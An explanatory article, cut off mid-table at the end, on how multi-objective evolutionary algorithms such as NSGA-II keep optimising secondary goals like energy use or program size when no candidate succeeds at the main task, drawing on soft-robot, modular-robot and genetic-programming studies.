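# How multi-objective evolutionary search optimises secondary goals when every candidate fails the main one

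## How evolutionary search handles several objectives at once

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search method based on natural selection. It generates many random candidates, keeps the better ones, alters them slightly and repeats. Engineers often give it more than one objective. For example, they may want a robot that travels far on little energy. Distance is then the main objective, the measure of what they chiefly want, and energy use is a secondary objective, a further measure that the search also selects for. If no candidate can walk yet, every robot scores zero for distance, but the robots still differ in energy use. The one that uses the least lies still with its motors barely running, and a search that scores both measures will favour it and its descendants. After enough generations the energy figures may look excellent, and someone who reads only those figures could mistake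 a motionless robot for an efficient walker.

### The evolutionary loop

The search starts from a population, a set of candidates that the program usually generates at random. Each candidate has a genotype, a data structure such as a list of numbers or a small network, from which the program builds the thing it will test. The program runs every candidate on the task, and a fitness function turns its performance into a score, or into several scores if there are several objectives. Selection gives candidates with better scores a higher chance of surviving and having offspring. The program creates offspring by copying genotypes and altering them through mutation, which makes small random changes, and crossover, which combines parts of two parents' genotypes. It then repeats the process with the next generation.

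Corucci, Cheney and colleagues (2017) ran this loop on simulated soft robots, some of which could not walk, in *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments*. The robots consist of small cubes of flexible material, called voxels. One network in the genotype determines which positions in the workspace contain a voxel and which voxels are active, meaning that they swell and shrink in a steady rhythm. A second network sets the frequency and timing of the rhythm. The algorithm used mutation without crossover, and the populations evolved for at least 5,000 generations.

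Genetic programming is the part of the field that evolves programs and formulas. Each candidate is a tree of operations, variables and constants, and crossover is common. In *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Liu, Virgolin and colleagues (2022) perform crossover by copying one parent and replacing a random branch of the copy with a random branch from the other parent.

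In both cases, the designer's goals affect the search only through the scores. Selection pressure on a trait is how strongly differences in that trait affect which candidates survive and reproduce. A score can exert selection pressure only if the candidates differ in it.

### Weighted sums and Pareto dominance

Ranking candidates by one score is trivial, but adding a second means the designer needs a rule for comparing a robot that travels far using a lot of energy with one that travels less far using little.

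A weighted sum turns the scores into a single number. The designer picks a weight for each objective before the run, and the program ranks candidates by the total:

F = w₁ × distance − w₂ × energy

The energy term has a minus sign because using less energy is better. In an invented example, robot A covers 10 metres with 60% of its body powered, and robot E covers no distance with 5% powered. If the weights are 1 for distance and 0.1 for energy, A scores 10 − 6 = 4 and E scores −0.5, so A wins. If the designer raises the energy weight to 0.25, A drops to −5 and E only to −1.25, so the motionless robot wins. The weights set how much energy use an extra metre is worth, and the designer has to choose them before knowing which trade-offs are possible.

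Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, call this the a priori approach because the designer sets preferences before the search. In the a posteriori approach, the search returns a set of candidates and the designer chooses among them after seeing the trade-offs. In the interactive approach, which they also describe, the designer revises the preferences during the run. The a posteriori approach usually compares candidates by Pareto dominance, which doesn't require weights. Candidate A dominates candidate B if A is no worse than B on every objective and better on at least one. For objectives f₁ to fₘ where lower values are better, this means fᵢ(A) ≤ fᵢ(B) for every i and fⱼ(A) < fⱼ(B) for at least one j.

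Dominance leaves many pairs of candidates unranked. Robot A goes further than robot E, but E uses less energy, so neither dominates the other, and this would remain true even if A went much further. The candidates that no other candidate dominates make up the non-dominated front. The front always includes the candidate with the lowest energy use, however badly it walks, or, if several tie for lowest, the one among them that travels furthest. A motionless robot can therefore appear on the front even when the search is working correctly. It marks the low-energy end of the trade-off, and the designer can ignore it as long as other robots on the front walk.

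### NSGA-II, step by step

The most widely used algorithm built on Pareto dominance is NSGA-II, the second version of the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm. Deb, Pratap and colleagues introduced it in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2002). Liu and colleagues surveyed five years of work on multi-objective genetic programming and found NSGA-II in about 70% of the papers, as either the main method or a baseline.

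In each generation, N parents produce N offspring, and the algorithm must cut the combined 2N candidates back to N. Parents compete with their offspring, so a good candidate can survive until another displaces it, a feature called elitism. Dominance alone cannot decide the cut because it orders only some pairs of candidates. The algorithm therefore extends dominance to a complete order using two quantities, rank and crowding distance (Zheng and Doerr, 2021, *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)*).

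The table follows one such cut for eight invented robots, four of which can survive.

| Robot | Distance (m) | Powered share of body | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60% | 1 | infinite |
| B | 8 | 45% | 1 | 0.66 |
| C | 7 | 40% | 1 | 0.76 |
| D | 4 | 25% | 1 | 1.34 |
| E | 0 | 5% | 1 | infinite |
| F | 6 | 50% | 2 | not needed |
| G | 0 | 20% | 2 | not needed |
| H | 3 | 55% | 3 | not needed |

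The algorithm first sorts the candidates into fronts. For each candidate, it counts how many others dominate it. Candidates with a count of zero form the first front and have rank 1. The algorithm sets them aside, and the remaining candidates that no other remaining candidate dominates form the second front. It repeats this until none remain. Robot F is in the second front because B and C both go further on less energy. G is also in the second front because neither E nor G covers any distance, and E uses less energy.

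Truncation keeps whole fronts in order of rank until it reaches one that does not fit. Here the first front is already too large, with five robots for four places, so crowding distance determines which four stay.

This second quantity measures how isolated a candidate is among the others on its front. The algorithm sorts the front by one objective and gives the first and last candidates an infinite value. Every other candidate gets the gap between its two neighbours, divided by the gap between the first and the last. The algorithm repeats this for each other objective and adds up the results. For robot C the neighbours are B and D, so its crowding distance is (8 − 4)/10 + (45 − 25)/55, or about 0.76. A larger distance is better, and the algorithm breaks ties at random.

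So the search keeps A and E first, then D, then C. It drops B, the second-best walker of the eight robots, and keeps the one that never moves.

Deb and colleagues wanted a population spread along the whole front, so they gave the candidates at its ends an infinite crowding distance, which protects them from removal. The candidate that travels furthest and the one that uses the least energy are protected equally. With three objectives, up to six candidates can hold an infinite value. Candidates in the middle of the front have no such protection. Zheng and Doerr point out that NSGA-II can lose a point on the front that it had already found, unlike simpler algorithms that keep every non-dominated candidate.

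The algorithm usually uses crowding distance again when it chooses parents. In Deb and colleagues' version, it draws two candidates and picks the one with the better rank, or the one with the larger crowding distance if their ranks are equal. Robot E would beat C or D and tie with A. NSGA-III, a later related algorithm, sorts candidates into fronts in the same way but replaces crowding distance with the distance to reference rays that the user defines beforehand (*Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis*, 2024).

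### Why designers add energy, material or size

In an example from Emmerich and Deutz, a drug should be potent, but it should also be cheap to synthesise and have few side effects. A search for potency alone would not penalise expensive molecules, so designers have good reason to add secondary objectives.

Corucci and colleagues gave their soft robots three objectives: maximise the distance the robot's centre of mass travelled in the allotted time, minimise the percentage of voxels that were active, and minimise the total number of voxels. The second objective was a proxy for energy use, since it measured the share of the body that was active and not the work the body did. They added it to obtain good compromises between speed and energy use. The third objective represented material, and they hoped it would produce more interesting body shapes, since a robot with a limited budget of voxels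 cannot remain a solid block.

In genetic programming, the usual secondary objective is program size. Searching for accuracy alone tends to produce formulas that are hard to read because they have far more components than they need, a problem known as bloat. Liu and colleagues note that interpretability is hard to define in general, so researchers minimise the number of components instead. Size and accuracy typically conflict because evolution tends to improve a formula by adding components.

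In *Beyond black-box optimization* (2014), Stéphane Doncieux and Jean-Baptiste Mouret reviewed the pressures that researchers add to evolutionary robotics and divided them into goal refiners and process helpers. Doncieux defines both terms in his slides *evo to devo* (2014). A goal refiner adds a requirement that changes which candidate counts as best, while a process helper makes the search more efficient without changing which candidate is best. By these definitions, the energy and material objectives are goal refiners. They describe a better walker, and there is no particular reason to expect them to help the search find a first walker.

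### The floor and the bootstrap problem

Finding the first candidate that succeeds at the main objective can be the hard part, because many tasks give no credit for being close. A random body with a random rhythm may need several features to be right by chance before it moves forward at all. Until some candidate has them together, all candidates score the same or nearly the same on the main objective. This shared score is the floor. For distance, it is zero or a little above.

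When every candidate in the first generation gets the lowest score, evolution cannot tell them apart. Evolutionary roboticists call this the bootstrap problem. *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (2015) traces it to fitness functions that set a goal too far beyond the robot's initial abilities, and ranks it as the main cause of failure on complex tasks. The problem is often pictured as a landscape in which height stands for fitness and the candidates are on a flat plateau, with no uphill direction for selection to follow.

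A search with distance as its only objective then has nothing to select on, so the population changes at random, which biologists call neutral drift. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes this as drifting into an uninteresting region of the possible designs. The paper treats deception as a related but separate problem. A deceptive fitness function has a slope, but it leads away from the goal.

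One remedy is to add a second objective. *Overcoming the bootstrap problem in evolutionary robotics using behavioral diversity* proposes rewarding candidates for behaving differently from one another until one of them scores above the minimum on the task. This diversity objective is a process helper, meant to guide the search while every candidate has the minimum score. An energy objective also affects the search at this stage, although nobody added it for that purpose. Robots that cannot walk still differ in how many active voxels they have, and the algorithm ranks them by that number.

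### Confounded objectives

Objectives are confounded when the search scores them together so that a good value on one can pass for success on another. The term comes from statistics, where two influences are confounded if the data cannot separate them. A low energy score, for example, can mean that a robot walks economically or that it does not walk at all. The designer wants the robot to use little energy per metre travelled. A robot that stays still has the best energy score in the population, even though its energy per metre is undefined.

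Confounding differs from conflict. Distance and energy conflict if walking further uses more energy, and a search can handle that well because the non-dominated front maps such conflicts. Confounding arises when someone reads the energy score as evidence about walking. A weighted sum makes this mistake easier, because the total can rise over many generations through energy savings alone while the distance stays at zero. Pareto dominance keeps the scores separate, and a plot of distance against energy would show every robot at zero distance, which a chart of average energy use would not show.

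## Soft robots that could not walk, and robots that could

Corucci and colleagues repeated their search with five materials, on land and in water, to learn how a body's stiffness affects the locomotion that evolves. The softest material, S1, had an elastic modulus (a measure of how strongly a material resists deformation) of 0.001 megapascals, and robots made of it never walked. Each of the other materials was ten times stiffer than the one before it, up to 10 megapascals for S5.

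Corucci and colleagues ran the search 15 times for each material in each environment. Each run used a different random seed, lasted 5,000 generations and had the same three objectives: distance, the percentage of active voxels and the number of voxels. They posted the study as a preprint in 2017 and published it in *Soft Robotics* in August 2018.

### Five materials on land

The simulated ground was smooth and flat. On it, the robots travelled further as the material became stiffer, up to S4.

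| Material | Elastic modulus (MPa) | What evolved on land |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.001 | Bodies that collapsed and sprawled |
| S2 | 0.01 | Crawling and inching |
| S3 | 0.1 | Bouncing and running, though the best robots needed a lot of material to hold up their weight |
| S4 | 1 | Upright walking |
| S5 | 10 | Upright walking, with no significant change in distance from S4 |

Corucci and colleagues explain the trend by how far a body sags under its own weight. They estimate that gravity deforms an S3 body by around 15%, an S4 body by about 1.5%, and an S5 body by 0.15%. At S4, the legs are stiff enough to stand on. The same scaling would give 1,500% for S1, which just means that an S1 body cannot hold itself up.

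The S1 robots did not walk, but they still scored slightly above zero for distance because sprawling and unfolding on the ground shifted their centre of mass a little. Yet they were the fastest swimmers. The researchers point out that a robot on land must overcome static friction before it moves at all, whereas almost any flapping in water may produce some thrust.

### The warning about passive material

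Corucci and colleagues warn that their S1 data could be misleading. If all the robots cover equally little distance, they argue, the search will optimise the remaining objectives without having to produce robots that work. It might, for example, add a lot of passive material to robots that cannot move. This would improve the energy score, and a reader comparing the five materials could wrongly conclude that S1 allows very efficient locomotion. The researchers add that the same problem affects every other measurement of the S1 robots, such as how branched their bodies are or how fast their rhythm is.

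This was a warning about interpreting the results, and the researchers did not test it in a separate experiment. A test would need S1 runs without the energy objective, to see whether the robots ended up with less passive material. Every treatment in the study used all three objectives, including two in which the population moved between land and water halfway through.

The measurements of the final populations fit the warning but don't settle it. From S2 to S5, stiffer robots had lower energy scores. That trend would predict the highest score for S1, the softest robots, but they did not have it. We would expect this if selection had been removing active voxels from bodies that couldn't use them. But neutral drift could produce the same pattern. An S2 robot may need a lot of muscle to crawl, while an S1 robot didn't need any particular amount, so S1 could have scored lower without any selection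 for passive tissue.

The number of voxels did not differ significantly between the materials on land, so there is no clear sign that S1 bodies grew by accumulating passive material. The search could still have turned active voxels into passive ones without changing a body's size. The researchers describe their algorithm as rather weak because its results varied widely from run to run, and with 15 runs per material, they could have missed a real difference.

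In his lecture slides *Evolutionary Developmental Soft Robotics*, Corucci (2017) follows the paper's advice. He states that locomotion on land cannot evolve at S1, and gives the trend towards better performance and lower energy use only for S2 to S5.

### What the percentage of active voxels rewards

The definitions of the objectives suggest where a search stuck at the floor would go, though this is inference and Corucci and colleagues did not test it. Their energy measure is a fraction:

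energy score = active voxels ÷ total voxels

A robot can lower this score by having fewer active voxels or more voxels in total. Only the first is likely to save energy. If a robot just adds passive voxels, the same muscles still contract but have more body to move.

*Evolving swimming soft-bodied creatures* (Corucci, Cheney and colleagues, 2016), a two-page forerunner of the study, called the measure "actuation energy" and defined it as the percentage of actuated voxels. The group's lecture slides call it "actuated tissue", which is closer to what it measures.

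The third objective, the number of voxels, works against padding. The table gives four invented bodies, all of which travel exactly zero metres.

| Body | Active voxels | Total voxels | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Padded with passive voxels | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| Half the active voxels made passive | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| One passive voxel | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The padded body has a better energy score than the original but uses twice the material, so neither dominates the other and both can survive. The body with half its active voxels made passive dominates both, because it matches the padded body's energy score with half the material and beats the original's energy score with the same amount of material.

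The single passive voxel dominates all the others. With every distance exactly zero, it would be the only point on the non-dominated front, and the energy and material objectives would no longer conflict. The paper's example, a robot with a lot of added passive material, is therefore a plausible intermediate stage, but these three objectives should eventually favour a tiny body with no muscle. If the software rejects bodies below some minimum size or without any muscle, the search would move towards the smallest and least active body it accepts.

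However, the S1 distances were not exactly zero. A large soft body may shift its centre of mass further than a small one when it collapses. Pareto dominance counts any difference, however small, so a large body that sprawls a few millimetres further would stay on the front alongside the tiny one. This might help explain why the S1 robots did not end up with significantly fewer voxels than the others.

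The percentage also leaves out much of what determines energy use in robots that do walk. It does not reflect how often the muscles contract, which the search could change, or how large the robot is. A robot with 5 active voxels out of 10 gets the same score as one with 500 out of 1,000.

Stiffness also complicates comparisons between materials. The energy needed to squeeze an elastic material by a given amount is proportional to its modulus, so S5 takes 10,000 times as much as S1. Corucci and colleagues report that stiffer robots consume less energy, but their evidence is that a smaller share of those robots' tissue is active. That may well go with lower energy use among robots made of the same material, but it cannot establish a difference between materials.

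### Swimmers that used little energy

The robots in the water experiments did move, but they showed a milder version of the same problem. The researchers set gravity to zero and modelled the water as simple drag, without vortices or fluid inertia. They limit their conclusions to this simulated world.

In water, the softest robots were the fastest on average, the reverse of the result on land. The stiffest robots, made of S5, had the lowest energy scores, but Corucci and colleagues do not accept this as proof that S5 is the most efficient material: "Energy alone does not tell the full story". For example, a hypothetical robot that swims 1 metre with 10% of its body active has a better energy score than one that swims 8 metres with 40% active, but it needs twice as much activity per metre.

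They therefore compared the materials by the energy that robots used at a given level of performance. For each material, they pooled the robots from all the runs, plotted distance against energy, and marked the non-dominated front. The intermediate material, S3, seemed to offer the best trade-offs. S5 had looked best on energy partly because its robots swam less.

This correction was possible because the swimmers covered a range of distances. No S1 robot walked on land, so there was no similar range of distances to compare.

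Passive tissue was also useful in the robots that moved. On land, many walkers had passive tissue along their backs for support and active tissue in their limbs. In water, many robots had passive tentacles that produced thrust as they trailed behind active parts of the body. A large share of passive voxels can therefore indicate good design in some robots but not in others.

### A cost on muscle in robots that moved

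An earlier experiment with voxel robots imposed a cost on muscle in a different way. In 2013, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved robots in a workspace of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels. The search could build them from two kinds of muscle, which expanded and contracted in opposite phases, and two kinds of inert support, soft and hard. It had a single fitness score:

fitness = distance × (1 − penalty ÷ maximum penalty)

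The researchers compared a treatment with no penalty to three that penalised the number of voxels, the amount of muscle, or the number of connections between voxels. Under the voxel penalty, a robot that fills 400 of the 1,000 positions has its distance multiplied by 0.6. Each of the four treatments had 35 runs of 1,000 generations, with a population of 30.

Robots evolved to move in all four treatments, and Cheney and colleagues judged overall performance to be similar. Only the penalty on muscle significantly lowered final fitness compared with no penalty (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁵), though if those fitness values include the penalty itself, part of the difference comes from how fitness was calculated. Robots that evolved under this penalty also contained more inert support material (p < 0.02).

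Corucci and colleagues warned about this kind of change in S1, but here it occurred in robots that worked. The penalties also changed how the robots moved. Three of the six common gaits never evolved without a penalty, including one in which the robot springs upright into the air and one in which it flaps a pair of arms.

Unlike the 2017 objectives, the scoring rule penalises the amount of muscle rather than its share of the body. A robot can therefore reduce the penalty only by having less muscle, not by adding passive voxels.

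The other difference is that the penalty multiplies the main score. A robot that does not move therefore scores zero however much it saves, whereas in a weighted sum it can score highest. If every candidate scores exactly zero, the penalty exerts no selection pressure and the population drifts.

The protection is weaker when the distance travelled is just above zero. Suppose one robot sprawls 0.010 body lengths with a penalty of 50%, and another sprawls 0.008 with a penalty of 10%. Their scores are 0.0050 and 0.0072, so the robot with the lower penalty wins even though it travels less far. Selection under this rule could therefore still move S1-like robots towards less muscle. But a robot that travelled 3 body lengths with a penalty of 90% would score 0.3, so a real walker would take over as soon as one appeared. Cheney and colleagues did not test a penalty on robots that were unable to move,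 so this part is inferred from the formula.

### Modular robots with a battery

Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Energy Efficiency on the Morphology and Behaviour of Evolved Robots*, used a more realistic measure of energy and compared runs with and without it. Their simulated robots consist of rigid modules: up to 20 bricks, up to 10 joints and one core, which holds the battery. Only the joints can move, and each has its own motor. At every simulation step, the program multiplies each motor's torque by its angular velocity, adds up the results and subtracts the total from the battery. The simulation ends early if the battery runs out.

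The baseline experiment selected for speed alone, while the battery experiment used NSGA-II to select for both speed and the charge left at the end. Each experiment was run 10 times with a population of 100 for 100 generations, giving 1,000 final-generation robots per experiment.

The robots in the battery experiment were generally much slower than those in the baseline. Only 9 of the final 1,000 exceeded 7 centimetres per second, the speed that Rebolledo and colleagues chose as acceptable, compared with 91 in the baseline. These fast robots averaged 7.4 joints in the battery experiment and 8.9 in the baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in speed could have come from the energy objective, the change in selection method, or both. NSGA-II protects slow robots that save energy, whereas the baseline did not reward saving energy.

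Rebolledo and colleagues also compared robots of similar size and found that those from the battery experiment were faster. Among robots with nine joints, the mean speed was 5.35 centimetres per second with the energy objective and 4.33 without it, a statistically significant difference. They suggest that the energy-efficient robots may have done better because their batteries lasted longer, giving them more time in the simulation. They take this as support for the hypothesis that selecting for energy efficiency can produce faster robots of the same size.

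However, the 71 robots compared from the battery experiment are likely to be a selected group, while the 940 from the baseline are nearly its whole population. Nine joints use a lot of energy, so a nine-joint robot in the battery experiment would usually have to be fast to avoid being dominated by a smaller one. The significance test also overstates the certainty because it treats robots from the same run as independent, although they are related.

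The non-dominated front in the battery experiment included robots made only of bricks. They had no joints and could not move, so they finished with a full battery. Measuring torque and angular velocity is much better than counting active voxels, but a motionless robot uses no energy by either measure, so the better measure does not lower its rank.

Rebolledo and colleagues note that these immobile robots lowered the median speed and widened its spread, but that fast robots could still evolve alongside them. A plot of speed against remaining charge shows both kinds. The immobile robots are at the low-energy end of a trade-off, and other robots on the same front fill in the rest of it, which never happened with the S1 robots on land.

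## Why selection turns to the remaining objectives

Neither the brick robots nor the S1 robots could walk, but the brick robots shared a population with robots that could move. A hypothetical example with five robots shows how much this matters to selection. Four of them travel exactly 0 metres, with 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of their voxels active. The fifth joins later and walks 5 metres with 60% of its voxels active.

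### Five robots

The four motionless robots tie on distance, so energy use decides every comparison between them. In each pair, the robot with less active tissue dominates because it is no worse on distance and better on energy. The robot with 0% active tissue therefore forms the first front alone, followed by the 20%, 40% and 60% robots, each in its own front. Sorting by energy alone would give the same order. If the top two survive, the average share of active voxels drops from 30% to 10% in one round of selection.

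| Robot | Front without the walker | Front with the walker | Front if the 40% robot also sprawls 0.01 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 60% active | – | 1 | 1 |
| Motionless, 60% active | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Motionless, 40% active | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Motionless, 20% active | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Idle, 0% active | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the walker changes little. It dominates the motionless 60% robot but not the other three, which use less energy. It joins the idle robot on the first front, and the other robots' ranks don't change. NSGA-II protects both robots on the first front equally because they are its end points, so a tournament between them is decided at random. Both are likely to survive, and the search can now build on the walker.

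If the 40% robot collapses and shifts its centre of mass by 0.01 metres, it moves from the third front to the first, because no other robot travels as far on as little energy. Dominance ignores how large a difference is, and crowding distance does not correct for this. The collapsed robot's neighbours on the front are the walker and the idle robot, so its crowding distance is 2, and it would still be 2 if it had walked 4.9 metres.

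This insensitivity helps if sprawling is a first step towards crawling, because Pareto selection keeps a useful candidate that a weighted sum might have discarded. But if the centimetre is just a by-product of how a soft body settles, or a rounding error in the simulator, the ranking depends on noise. The S1 robots all sprawled a little, so selection could have sorted them partly by distance without bringing them any closer to walking.

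### How far the average moves in one generation

Fronts give an order but no rate of change. The rate is easier to work out for proportional selection, in which a candidate's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score. Suppose the score is

w = k × distance + 100 − E

where E is the percentage of active voxels and k is the weight on distance. The four motionless robots score 40, 60, 80 and 100, whatever k is.

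Biologists have a general formula for this kind of change, the Price equation, named after George Price. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let qᵢ be the share of the population that has trait value zᵢ and score wᵢ, and let w̄ be the average score. Selection changes that share to qᵢwᵢ/w̄. The average trait value therefore changes by

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1)zᵢ = Cov(w, z)/w̄

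Cov(w, z) is the covariance of score and trait: the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is negative if candidates with high scores tend to have low values of the trait. For the four robots, with E as the trait:

- The average of w × E is (40 × 60 + 60 × 40 + 80 × 20 + 100 × 0)/4 = 1,600.
- The product of the averages is 70 × 30 = 2,100.
- The covariance is 1,600 − 2,100 = −500, and −500/70 is about −7.1.

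So average actuation falls from 30% to about 22.9% in one round, before any mutation, and would fall to 17.0% in a second. After ten rounds it would be about 2%, and idle robots would make up about 90% of a very large population. This is a simple case of population collapse, in which near-identical candidates that are good only on a secondary objective take over the population.

The full equation has a second term that covers all changes between parents and their offspring, including mutation. If mutation added 2 percentage points of active tissue to every offspring, the average after the first round would be 24.9%. In a robot with no muscle, mutation can add muscle but not remove it, so the population's average would probably settle somewhat above 0%.

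Frank calls the equation a mathematical tautology because it rewrites the total change in another form, and he discusses critics who say it therefore explains nothing. This objection matters less here because the designer has specified the score, so the formula gives a definite prediction. However, it covers only one generation, and each later one needs a new calculation. Price meant the mathematics to apply "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general", which includes selection among robots in a simulator.

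The covariance also shows why a larger weight on distance doesn't help at the floor. For the score above, it splits into two parts:

Cov(w, z) = k × Cov(distance, z) − Cov(E, z)

If every robot travels the same distance, the first part is zero for every trait and every value of k, so all the selection comes from energy. When the population includes the walker, distance also affects selection. With k = 20, the walker scores 140 and its expected share of the population rises from 20% to 33% in one round, while average actuation falls only from 36% to 35.2%.

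Traits that the score ignores can shift too. Suppose the four motionless robots have 2, 3, 3 and 6 limbs, and the idle robot is the one with 6. The average then rises from 3.5 to 3.9 limbs in one round, although limbs aren't scored. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) stresses that the covariance does not show causation. The trait may cause high fitness, fitness may cause the trait, or something else may cause both. This is why Corucci and colleagues extended their warning to measurements such as how branched the S1 bodies were. A trend in limbs or passive tissue at the floor may only reflect which bodies happened to have little muscle.

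The selection rule affects how fast average actuation changes. If the designer had written the score as 1,000 − E, the robots would score between 940 and 1,000, and average actuation would fall by only 0.5 points in the first round. The Pareto ranking would not change, because the robots would stay in the same order.

### Neutral drift and what it explores

If distance is the only objective and all four robots score zero, selection treats them alike. The covariance of score with any trait is then zero, and so is the expected change in that trait. The population still changes by chance, which is called neutral drift. The average of four offspring drawn at random from these robots typically differs from 30% by about 11 percentage points, which is more than the 7.1 points that selection for energy produced. In a population of 100 with the same spread, the typical chance difference is about 2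 points.

In a small population, drift can therefore hide or imitate selection for low energy over one generation. Selection becomes distinguishable from drift over time and across repeated runs, because it keeps pushing the average in the same direction. Biased mutation can also produce a steady trend. If mutations remove muscle more often than they add it, actuation will fall even without selection for low energy.

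Drift can help the search even while scores stay the same. Many different genotypes have the same score, and single mutations connect them into what biologists call a neutral network. As a population drifts along this network, mutation keeps producing new neighbours, one of which may be better.

Milano and Nolfi (2018), in *Scaling Up Cartesian Genetic Programming through Preferential Selection of Larger Solutions*, compared drift among tied candidates with a fixed preference for the larger ones. They evolved logic circuits to determine whether the number of ones in the input is even. Each genotype described 100 nodes, most of which usually had no connection to the output. In every generation, one parent produced four mutated offspring, and the standard algorithm replaced the parent if an offspring was at least as good. The altered algorithm broke ties by keeping the larger circuit, counting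 only the nodes that affected the output.

With six inputs, the standard algorithm solved the problem in 24 of 30 runs. The altered algorithm solved it in all 30 according to the main text, but in 96% according to a summary table. It also needed fewer generations on average (38,320 against 59,746). With eight inputs, both algorithms solved the problem in 20% of runs. A preference for size helped with eight inputs only when the mutation rate also adapted during the run; success then rose from 16% to 76%.

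Milano and Nolfi attribute the advantage to how circuits respond to mutation. A small circuit has few working parts for a mutation to break, so its offspring usually keep its score, and drift already tends to lead towards such robust circuits. But for the same reason, mutations rarely make a small circuit do anything new, whereas larger circuits have more varied offspring. A possible objection is that larger circuits were simply better suited to the task. *Evolving Graphs with Semantic Neutral Drift* (2018) raises a similar doubt about its own method, because the changes meant to encourage drift also enlarged the active part of its programs, and that growth might explain the improvement.

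Milano and Nolfi favoured larger circuits, whereas most designers try to minimise size or energy. They didn't test a preference for smaller circuits, and their circuits could earn partial credit, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what happens when every candidate gets the lowest score on the main objective. Their explanation still fits the idle robot well. The robot has no muscle for its rhythm network to act on, so mutations can change the rhythm for generations without changing how the robot moves.

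In the invented example, suppose an offspring of the motionless 60% robot has a 1% chance of walking, because it has enough muscle and only its rhythm is wrong, and the other robots' offspring have no chance. Under drift, the expected chance per offspring in the whole population stays at 0.25%. Under proportional selection for low energy, it falls to 0.14% after one round and 0.07% after two, because the search is discarding the bodies closest to walking. If the only robots within reach of walking had very little muscle, the same selection would raise the chance.

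### Candidates that are hard to dominate

Pareto selection can also retain poor candidates when good ones are available. Ikeda, Kita and Kobayashi (2001), in *Failure of Pareto-based MOEAs*, call a candidate a dominance-resistant solution if it is extremely poor on at least one objective but the search hardly ever finds anything that dominates it. Their example has two variables, x and y, each between −50 and 50, and three objectives to minimise:

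x², (x − 20)² and y²

The best trade-offs have y = 0 and x between 0 and 20. The point x = 8, y = 40 is far from them, with objective values of 64, 144 and 1,600. The point x = 12, y = 6 is much closer, with values of 144, 64 and 36, but it does not dominate the first point because it is worse on x². Any change to x from 8 makes at least one of the first two objectives worse, so only points with x exactly equal to 8 and y closer to zero can dominate the first point. A random change to both variables will practically never produce one.

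Such points make up about 20% of the search space. Ikeda and colleagues ran a simple Pareto-based algorithm with a population of 100, and its candidates stayed scattered over the whole strip between x = 0 and x = 20. With an algorithm that did not use dominance, the candidates gathered near the correct line.

*Weak Pareto Boundary* (Zheng, Deng and Wang, 2025) shows that two objectives are enough to cause the problem. The paper measures a candidate's resistance as 1/p, where p is the probability that a newly sampled candidate dominates it. If one new candidate in 50 would dominate it, its resistance is 50. The most resistant candidates lie on what the paper calls the weak Pareto boundary. No candidate beats them on every objective, but some candidate could match them on one objective and beat them on another.

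Robots can lie on such a boundary too. Suppose a robot without muscle can travel up to 0.3 metres by collapsing. One that travels 0 metres is then not optimal, but only another robot with exactly 0% active voxels can dominate it. Zheng and colleagues assume that new candidates land evenly across all feasible objective values, which makes the chance of landing exactly on the boundary zero and the resistance infinite. This assumption overstates the problem for voxel robots. Voxels come in whole numbers, and the offspring of a robot without muscle will often have none either, so another such robot that sprawls further is not especially unlikely.

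Resistance also rises steeply near the boundary. With two objectives, halving a candidate's distance from the boundary roughly doubles its resistance. With three, as in Corucci and colleagues' study, the same halving roughly quadruples it at some boundaries. The algorithm tends to keep candidates near the boundary and breed from them, which produces more candidates there.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The dilemma between eliminating dominance-resistant solutions and preserving boundary solutions*, measured the damage to NSGA-II by comparing it with five other algorithms on four three-objective test problems, running each 30 times. They defined error as the average distance from points on the true front to the nearest candidate found. NSGA-II's error was 1.03 on the first problem, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the others, and 3.44 on the third, compared with less than 0.07. The gaps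 on the other two problems were much smaller, and NSGA-II had a lower error than one of the five algorithms on the second problem and two on the fourth.

Wang and colleagues found that algorithms which remove dominance-resistant candidates also tend to lose genuine end points of a sharply curved front, because both kinds of candidate are excellent on one objective and terrible on another. For example, if no muscle-free body can travel at all, the idle robot is a genuine end point, even though it is useless as a walker.

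These test problems show how poor candidates can survive alongside good ones, in populations that vary on every objective. At the floor, where every candidate fails the main objective, there are no good candidates.

### An extra objective can speed up the search or block it

When every candidate gets the lowest score on the main objective, a secondary objective gives the search a direction it would otherwise lack. Whether this helps depends on where that direction leads. Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?*, proved that adding a second objective can make the same problem either much easier or much harder.

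Their candidates are strings of n bits, and their main objective, plateau₁, scores a string x as follows:

- n + 2 if x consists entirely of ones
- n + 1 if x is a block of ones followed by a block of zeros, with at least one of each
- the number of zeros in x otherwise

For n = 4, the string 1111 scores 6, and 1000, 1100 and 1110 all score 5. The string 0000 scores 4 and 0101 scores 2. A search that starts at random usually adds zeros first, because they raise the score. It then reaches the plateau, typically far from the string of all ones, and has to cross it without guidance.

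The simplest algorithm in the analysis keeps one string, flips each bit with probability 1/n and accepts the result if it is no worse. On the plateau, it accepts both longer and shorter blocks of ones, so it drifts neutrally along a line of about n strings. This takes on the order of n² accepted steps, each needing about n attempts, for a total on the order of n³ attempts.

The version of the algorithm used for two objectives keeps one string for each non-dominated combination of scores it has found. With a single objective, it behaves like the simple algorithm. In the table, O gives an upper limit on how the time grows with n, and Θ gives the exact rate of growth, both ignoring constant factors.

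| Objectives | Strings tested before the search finishes |
|---|---|
| plateau₁ alone | Θ(n³) on average |
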